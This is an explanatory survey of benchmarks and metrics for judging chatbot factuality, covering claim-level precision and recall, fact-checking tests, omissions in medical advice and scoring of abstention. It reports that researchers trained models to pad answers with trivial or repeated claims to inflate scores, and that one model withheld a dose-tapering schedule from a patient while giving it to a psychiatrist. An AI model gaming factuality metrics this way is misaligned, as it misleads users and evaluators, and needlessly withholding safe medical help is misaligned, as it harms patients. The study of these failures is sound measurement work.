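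Some medical benchmarks avoid the problem of splitting by using narrower questions. Med-HALT, one of several described in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), includes fake medical questions to test whether a model can identify them as fake. It also tests whether a model can give the title of a medical paper from its catalogue number. Such answers are easy to grade, but they reveal little about whether a model would draw the wrong conclusion from a patient's record.

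### Posts on social media

On the social network X, people publicly ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true, so a wrong verdict can mislead anyone who reads the thread. Here the model checks claims written by people. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this use with material from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to posts on X.

Singh and colleagues started with notes from 2025 that other users had rated helpful. GPT-5.5 turned each post and its note into self-contained claims, labelling a claim false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. This produced 15,992 claims about politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. The 3,578 most recent claims form the test set. Because the process is automatic, they can repeat it with newer notes, which makes it harder for models to do well by remembering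 old claims.

The labels depend on the notes, which can be wrong or irrelevant. When the team independently judged the truth of a sample of claims, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels. Some of the disagreements involved contested questions, such as the status of Kashmir. In others, GPT-5.5 had altered the claim, for example by softening "the highest" to "among the highest". A checker that matched the team's judgements exactly would therefore disagree with about one label in ten.

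The table gives macro-F1 for the three models that Singh and colleagues tested both with and without web search. A program that called every claim true would score 38.6%.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 54.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9% | 71.6% | 83.8% |

Without reasoning or search, GPT-5-nano did no better than that program. Reasoning helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third, while search helped all three. Grok draws heavily on social media, so it may sometimes have found the original post together with its note.

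Overall scores can hide large differences between languages. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.6% on Japanese claims about finance and 59.5% on French ones, although each group had only a little over 100 claims. The choice of sources may contribute to such differences. Stanford HAI, a research institute, audited six chatbots' answers about the news and found that nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, though five of the six BBC services used in the audit publish in other languages.

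Singh and colleagues also gave the models the web addresses that the notes cited. Grok gained 2.0 points while citing about a third fewer pages, and GPT-5-nano gained 1.5. Gemini didn't shift towards the suggested sites, and its score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

Models can improve much more when the evidence already contains the answer. In the PolitiFact test described by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised macro-F1 from 0.27 to 0.90 in the best set-up. This is closer to looking up a verdict than to checking a claim. It would help when an old rumour returns, but not with a claim that nobody has checked yet. Singh and colleagues make the same point about waiting for a Community Note.

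### What companies report about ordinary conversations

To estimate how often models are wrong in everyday use, OpenAI runs an automatic check on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looks for errors. OpenAI publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The news site Aigazine gives the results from the card for GPT-5.2.

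| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 did best on both measures, but GPT-5.1 had done worse than its predecessor. If 5.8% of answers contain a major error and the errors are independent, someone who asks ten questions has a 45% chance of getting at least one such answer ($1 - 0.942^{10}$), even though an error rate of 0.8% sounds negligible.

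GPT-5.2 Thinking had a higher error rate on HalluHard, 38% even with search, mostly because HalluHard's questions are harder than everyday ones and it also fails a claim for a faulty citation. Neither figure is the model's general error rate. The higher one is more relevant to legal work and the lower one to everyday questions.

Set-up errors can also affect published scores. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. On 22 September it revised the model's results on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI also warns that changes in graders and datasets make its safety-test scores hard to compare across system cards. The same caution applies to factuality scores, since a new grader can change the measured error rate even if the model stays the same.

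### Full Fact: people as the checkers

A company that tests its own model chooses the prompts, the grader and the results it publishes. Full Fact argues that "AI companies should not be marking their own homework", and first published its benchmark in October 2026 to try to provide an independent alternative. Its fact-checkers wrote reference answers to the benchmark's 22 questions, which range from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and published them with the analysis.

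Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five criteria. Factuality means that claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency covers citing good sources, admitting uncertainty and separating fact from opinion. Timeliness means giving current information and recognising when it may be out of date. Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility includes staying balanced on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation.

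None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. They failed in other ways, and a claim-by-claim checker would catch only some of those failures.

| Failure | Would a claim-by-claim checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| An outdated figure or policy presented as current | Yes, if its evidence is up to date |
| A rule from one UK nation presented as if it applied everywhere | Sometimes, depending on how it words the claim |
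| Claims without a clear source | Only if it also checks citations |
| Different answers to the same question | Not from a single answer |
| An answer that stops making sense | Often not, if the few claims it contains are true |

The second failure is the hardest for a checker to handle. Suppose a chatbot tells someone in Cardiff that patients pay a charge for NHS prescriptions. That is true in England, but prescriptions are free in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. A checker that looks up the claim as written may find a page about England and accept it. If it first adds "in the United Kingdom", a strict verifier will reject the claim because it is only partly true, while a lenient one may accept it. If it adds "in England", the claim is true, and the chatbot gets credit for a fact that doesn't apply to the person who asked. The checker needs to know where the user lives to reach the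 right verdict.

Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the expressions of uncertainty that Full Fact wants to measure. HalluHard's instructions for legal answers tell the extractor to skip them. That is sensible for checking facts, but a chatbot that warns that its figures may be out of date then gets the same score as one that gives the same figures with full confidence. Checking claims one by one also cannot measure balance, because a one-sided answer can consist entirely of true claims.

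Some claims also depend on evidence that a text-based checker can't process. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact describes how its staff caught Grok misidentifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. A search for news of fires in Tel Aviv would not establish what the video shows.

People can notice all of this, but 22 questions cover very little of what the public asks about, and automatic tests can cover more. CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from the ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, compares models' answers about public services with information on the government's website, gov.uk. The answers were highly variable in quality, with a long tail of poor ones. When researchers gave the models example answers to follow, they wrote less and became less accurate, because a larger share of what they wrote had no support on gov.uk.

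## Scores: precision, recall and what was left out

Factual precision gives the Curie biography 86% and takes no account of its silence about polonium and radium. A score that does needs a second quantity, factual recall, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the text does contain. Recall is harder to compute than precision, because a text doesn't show which facts it lacks.

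### Precision, recall and F1@K

Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, avoided the problem by counting claims. Let $N$ be the number of verifiable claims in a text and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. In the notation of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the three scores are

$$Pr = \frac{S}{N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot Pr \cdot R_K}{Pr + R_K}$$

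with $F_1@K = 0$ if no claim is supported. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and the evaluator chooses it. $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two.

The Curie biography has seven verifiable claims, six of them supported.

| $K$ | Precision | Recall at $K$ | $F_1@K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
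| 20 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Cutting the biography down to its first sentence, which makes two true claims, lowers $F_1@5$ to 0.57 and $F_1@20$ to 0.18.

### What the choice of K assumes

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes $K$ as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. Usually nobody can list every claim an ideal answer should include, so $K$ replaces the list with a number.

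That number also determines how much a model gains by guessing. The formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N + \max(S, K)}$$

Suppose the chatbot could add one more claim about Marie Curie but isn't sure it's true. At $K = 20$, adding the claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 22% chance of being true. At $K = 5$, the chance must be above about 87%. The score therefore rewards long answers with some guesswork when $K$ is high and stopping early when it is low.

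Wei and colleagues used the score on LongFact, their set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes its $K$ as the median number of claims that a collection of models produced. The paper objects that how much a good answer should contain depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants, not on how much models usually write. If the models in a comparison make more claims, the median rises and the same concise answer scores lower. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single $K$ for all questions misjudges coverage, because some questions need far more facts than others.

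Whatever its value, $K$ treats all true claims as interchangeable. Six details about Curie's childhood would count as much as six about her research.

### True claims that add nothing

A chatbot can raise its scores by padding its answers with trivial or repetitive claims. Adding 14 true claims to the Curie biography, such as that she was a person, that she was a scientist and that she worked in science, would raise its precision from 86% to 95% and its $F_1@20$ from 0.44 to 0.98, even though it would still give the wrong place of death.

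In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly padding could affect factuality scores. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and the far weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to write biographies full of either obvious facts or repetition. They then scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without their own filter, also called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
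| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points above Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat one.

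Core sits between the splitter and the verifier. It starts from a short list $H$ of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous", and gives each claim $c$ a weight:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

"Marie Curie was a person" is almost certain given the list, so its weight is close to zero, while "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is very unlikely for a random person and has a high weight. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. If a text includes both the claim that Curie won a Nobel Prize and the claim that she won the 1911 prize in chemistry, Core sends only one of them to the verifier.

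The weights also discourage texts from hedging by listing alternatives. If a text says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, a checker that judges the two claims separately will score it half right. Core selects the less probable combined claim, that the coin landed both ways, so the text scores zero.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues changed many of the true claims in ordinary biographies to false ones and then added filler. With enough filler, the damaged biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with the Core filter. The filter made little difference to the scores of Mistral's ordinary biographies, so it matters most when a developer trains a model to score well.

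Later work adopted Core and added other filters. Wanner and colleagues used Core to remove duplicates in their study of DnDScore and recommended it to others. However they split the text, an average of 19 to 25 claims per biography remained. Filtering by relevance can also lower scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that for methods that produce long answers, it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of general prompts.

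Core measures how surprising a claim is, but a surprising claim can be unimportant. A claim about Curie's shoe size would be more surprising than the claim that she was a physicist, but few readers would want to know it.

### When the missing fact is the answer

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how scores change when an answer's most important fact is missing or wrong. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in answer to each of 6,733 questions, then produced two altered versions of each answer, one omitting the key fact and one changing it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the first version omitted the sentence identifying him as Apache, and the second called him Sioux.

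Wanner and colleagues borrowed a distinction from research on search engines. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees proposed listing the pieces of information, or "nuggets", that a good answer to a query could contain, and marking each as "vital" or merely "okay". Wanner's team had GPT-4o sort both the claims in an answer and the expected facts this way, then computed precision and recall for the vital ones alone. The table gives averages for questions with a single answer.

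| Score | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all expected facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital expected facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the answer to the question left FActScore almost unchanged. Even precision on vital claims did not reflect the omission, but recall on vital facts fell by almost half.

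They also tried a pass-or-fail rule that fails an answer if it lacks even one vital fact. It failed 68% of the answers without the key fact but also 54% of the originals, so a failure is weak evidence about any particular answer. GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them and rated the importance of each claim, which probably makes the results look more consistent than they would with human ratings.

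*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark that uses human ratings. Its 1,913 claims come from models' answers to 85 questions, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance. The questions concern misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest were mostly background. All six language models tested as checkers were less accurate on the direct answers than on the supplementary claims. An ordinary average therefore gives most of its weight to claims that matter less and that checkers judge more reliably.

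### Building a list of expected facts

Liu and colleagues replaced $K$ with an actual list. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts, 649 from people's conversations with chatbots and 447 from Reddit forums such as r/askscience. They excluded questions like "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", which have too many acceptable answers for a list to cover.

Recall is the share of the expected facts that a model's answer covers. For the chatbot prompts, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote an answer. The VeriFact checker tested these answers against the web, and the supported claims became the expected facts. For the Reddit prompts, the expected facts came from highly upvoted human-written answers.

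VeriFact uses SAFE's method to split an answer into claims, then repairs them. From an answer about gold, SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition "if the demand for gold as jewelry were to disappear". VeriFact uses three language models to find such gaps and missing causal or temporal links, and a model then rewrites the claims or adds new ones. These faults also affect precision. When people completed the faulty claims by hand, a quarter of the verdicts changed, with far fewer claims supported and more contradicted.

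One example from Liu and colleagues is the question of why English is not the official language of the United States, written before an executive order made it official in March 2025. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the most common language but that the country had no official one. The reply scored 100% for precision and 34% for recall. The low recall reflects how unhelpful the answer is, but 34% is still too high for a reply that gives no reason.

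The table shows recall for seven of the twelve models tested. Each of the first four models either helped write the list for the chatbot prompts or belongs to the same family as a model that did.

| Model | Recall, list written by models | Recall, list written by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.4% | 13.8% |
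| Mistral 123B | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 61.5% | 17.5% |

These four took the top four places among the twelve on the list written by models, but came fifth, first, seventh and ninth on the list written by people. The prompts also differ, and the gaps in the last column are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if models score well on lists they wrote themselves. Liu and colleagues warn that the four scores may be inflated.

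Liu and colleagues attribute the low figures for Reddit to the greater variety of human answers. A list compiled from several people's answers also includes each writer's asides, and no sensible reply would contain them all. The figures therefore don't mean that models left out five sixths of what mattered.

### Weighting the list

Jafari and colleagues draw their list from documents and give each fact a weight. They search Wikipedia or the web for the user's question, have a language model extract facts from the results, and merge duplicates. A second prompt asks a model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is. If $r$ and $s$ are the two ratings, the importance of a fact $f$ is

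$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{f\ \text{covered}} \text{imp}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{imp}(f)}$$

Here is how it might work for the Curie biography, with invented ratings and $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

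| Expected fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Discovered polonium and radium with Pierre Curie | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No |
| Was born in Warsaw | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Organised mobile X-ray units in the First World War | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | No |
| Moved to Paris in 1891 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | No |

The biography covers two of five facts, so its unweighted recall is 40%. Its weighted recall is 3.25/7, or 46%. If it mentioned the two elements instead of her birthplace, unweighted recall would stay at 40% but weighted recall would rise to 57%.

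Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and on samples of 200 prompts from the LongFact and LongForm collections. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list of facts, but the absolute scores are harder to interpret.

| GPT-4o-mini's answers | Precision | Recall (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| LongFact | 38.6% | 42.6% |
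| LongForm | 33.4% | 7.2% |

A precision of 13% on biographies is far below the 58% that the older ChatGPT got in the FActScore study. The main reason is probably that a claim counted as supported only if the documents retrieved for the whole question backed it. Most of the failed claims were unsupported, not contradicted. Recall may be low partly because the model making the list was instructed to choose facts that offer "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. An answer that covers the basics would miss many such facts. On LongFact, three of the six models, including GPT-4o-mini, had higher recall than precision, although Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall.

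### Who decides what belongs on the list

A list of expected facts is a judgement about what a reader needs, and in most of these systems a language model makes that judgement. If that model and the model under test both omit a fact, the score does not fall. *MAD-Fact* (2025), for example, has several strong models answer a question and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. A warning that most of the models omit would therefore get a low weight.

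Even a careful human has no obvious way to set the weights for an open-ended question. Wanner and colleagues note that in a biography it isn't clear whether someone's occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most, and they don't settle where the weights should come from.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, answer the charge of circularity in two ways. Their systems take the expected facts from a given set of texts instead of a model's memory, and some versions limit the model to small, separate tasks, such as deciding whether one statement implies another. The first point is sound but limited, because whoever picks the texts now decides which facts are expected. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that if the texts contain misinformation, an answer loses points for leaving it out.

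Their own results count against the second point. They checked 50 outputs of each version by hand. The version that compared single statements was fully correct in 48% of cases, and the one that compared answers to questions about the texts was fully correct in 66%. The version that gave a model everything and asked what was missing left the most to the model's discretion, and it was fully correct in 88%.

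A better defence of weighting is that ordinary precision also weights claims, by counting them all equally, and hardly anyone believes they are equally important. People can also agree on importance when the question is specific. Two new annotators checked 50 claims from Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, and both matched the original importance label on 96% of them.

Specialists can make the list where errors could cause serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, and specialists rated each for benefit and possible harm. Their ratings of clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions were close to one another 95.5% of the time. This took 12,747 ratings, which is hard to repeat for every question people ask a chatbot.

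### True claims, misleading answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, and gets this reply:

Isotretinoin is an oral medicine that treats severe acne by reducing the oil your skin makes. A course usually lasts four to six months, and most people's skin clears after one course.

All five claims are true, but the reply leaves out that isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy. A reader who could become pregnant might take it without knowing the risk.

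The next table gives scores for this reply, a version that adds the warning, and a version that instead adds that the drug often dries the lips. The scores are based on an assumed list of seven expected facts: the five in the original reply, the warning, and the dry lips. The warning has an importance of 2 and the others 1 each.

| Score | Original reply | With the warning | With dry lips instead |
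|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $F_1@5$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $F_1@20$ | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| Unweighted recall | 71% | 86% | 86% |
| Weighted recall | 63% | 88% | 75% |
| Contains every vital fact | No | Yes | No |

All three versions get perfect precision and $F_1@5$. $F_1@20$ and unweighted recall rise equally with any true addition, so adding the warning improves them no more than adding a remark about lips. Core would not help, because the five claims are distinct and none is trivial. Weighted recall distinguishes the two additions, but it still gives the version without the warning 75%, because several harmless facts make up for one dangerous omission. Only the pass-or-fail rule would fail that version for the omission, and only if the list includes the warning and marks it as vital.

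A checker without such a list has to detect what is missing itself. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews that mislead by omission, found that general models often failed to spot them, while reasoning models caught more but raised more false alarms. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often infer how readers would interpret an influential public message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on missing information.

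Omissions of this kind are common in language models' medical advice. In Wu and colleagues' test of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test, and recall was lower than precision for nearly every model.

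*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores omissions separately. The benchmark has 60 medical scenarios, most designed so that excessive caution would be dangerous. In one, a patient with ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, whose psychiatrist has retired, asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus warned the patient that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested ways to get a prescription, but it gave a schedule for reducing the dose only when the same case came from a psychiatrist.

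Gringras rates each answer from 0 to 3 for harmful statements and from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for statements and 1.13 for omissions, though the omission average includes empty answers, almost all of which had hit a length limit. The omission scores also depend heavily on the grading method. Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers against a physician's list of six to eight critical actions for each scenario. Gemini 3 Flash used a general scale and found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the answers where Claude had found one. Two physicians who used the general scale agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that Gemini missed the omissions because of the scale rather than the model.

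## Short questions and the choice not to answer

A chatbot can leave polonium out of a biography of Marie Curie without showing that it lacks information about the element. If someone asks it which elements she discovered, it has to name them, name the wrong ones, or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Short-question benchmarks grade these replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ranking of models can depend on how a benchmark combines the three counts.

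### From TruthfulQA to SimpleQA

TriviaQA and Natural Questions are early sets of short questions. TruthfulQA, from 2022, asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that all three are now saturated, meaning that modern models score so well that the results no longer separate the best ones.

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder replacement. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 questions, which cover subjects from history to television. One question asks which university awarded David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%.

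Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number of questions. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of $c/n$, the share of all questions answered correctly, and $c/(c+i)$, the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

$$F = \frac{2c}{n + c + i}$$

This score gives only a weak reason to decline. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and an average of $2q$ to the numerator, where $q$ is the chance of being right, so it raises the expected score whenever $q$ is above $F/2$. For example, a model with a score of 50% gains on average by guessing when its chance of being right is only 30%.

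### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues at Google found many faults in SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, almost a third of its questions asked for a date, and some reference answers were wrong. They kept one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI companies use their content. After all these changes, 1,000 questions remained.

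They also changed the grading. The original instructions required numbers to be correct to the last digit of the reference answer. Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,578 visitors in 2018, so the old grader rejected the answer 2,111,532. For numbers of that size, the new grader accepts answers within about 5%. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing guesses.

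Removing faulty questions made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered incorrectly. This may put those models and closely related ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored significantly lower on the revised test than on the original SimpleQA, by 3.5 to 4.4 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score, 55.6%. The table shows four of the other twelve models. The last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

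| Model | Attempted | Correct | Correct when attempted | F1 | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% | 24.6% | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 23.4% | −50.5 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were right equally often when they answered, but GPT-5 answered far more questions. The equal rates don't show equal knowledge, because each model could decline to answer. GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini had almost the same F1 score, although o4-mini answered 73.5% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 23.1% for GPT-5 Mini.

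These models had no search tool. Haas and colleagues report that models with one get nearly perfect scores, so SimpleQA Verified is useful only as a test of the knowledge stored in a model.

### FACTS: memory, search, documents and images

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four parts of Google's FACTS suite. In Parametric, models answer 2,104 short questions from memory. In Search, they can use a search tool. In Grounding, they write long answers based on a supplied document, and in Multimodal, they answer questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies. Half of the Parametric questions are private, and the data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

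The Parametric questions cover topics that many users ask about, and Wikipedia contains every answer. A model that answers wrongly has therefore probably failed to recall something in its training data. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that were hard for a group of open models. The table gives some of their results from December 2025.

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal | Average |
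|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

The first and last of these models are 60 points apart on Parametric but only 16 apart on Search. Claude's low Parametric score may partly reflect a tendency to decline questions, since its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, declined almost two thirds of those in SimpleQA Verified.

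An answer passes Multimodal only if it covers the essential facts on a list written by people and contradicts nothing on that list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's description of a mural by Kay Rosen included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the colour of the artist's name as white instead of black.

### One set of answers, two rankings

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines 50.

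| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all questions correct) | 50% | 40% |
| Correct when attempted | 56% | 80% |
| F1 | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | 30 |

A scores higher on accuracy, B scores much higher on right minus wrong, and the two are nearly equal on F1. A's ten extra right answers may be worth having if the user can easily check each answer. B is probably safer for someone who will act on the answers unchecked, because it gives 30 fewer wrong ones.

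### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that scores models on right answers minus wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

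GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation. It then filtered out questions that were too similar, too easy or ambiguous, and revised others. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised question specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. GPT-5 dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a particular page rather than the subject.

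Models answer without tools and are instructed to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

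$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong, because its denominator leaves out correct answers. For model A above, the rate is 40/50, or 80%, though only 44% of A's answers are wrong. For model B, it is 10/60, or 17%.

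Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported its first results in November 2025, and only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8 because it had an accuracy of 36% and gave fewer wrong answers. Of the six fields tested, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

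A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. They also note that the questions are all in English, rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, and may suit models related to GPT-5, which wrote the questions.

### Version 1.1 and the current leaders

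The best net score rose from 4.8 to 43 in well under a year, with Claude Fable 5 listed by Artificial Analysis as the leader. In October 2026 the company replaced the question set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set, so a drop between the two versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

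Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The figures for the other three models in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October. Some entries follow from the definitions. For example, subtracting Fable's net score from its accuracy gives the 12% of questions it got wrong.

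| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | 67 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 4% | about 38% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 46 | 4% |

The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% on the high setting and 4% on medium, so either figure is incomplete without its setting. The result for Fable 5.2 also allows for a fallback, in which another model answers some of the questions. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions for the earlier Fable 5.

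Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but Fable gives only about three times as many wrong answers. The rates exaggerate the difference because each is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and Fable has fewer of those. Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Argon, but its net score is eight points higher because it answers many more questions correctly.

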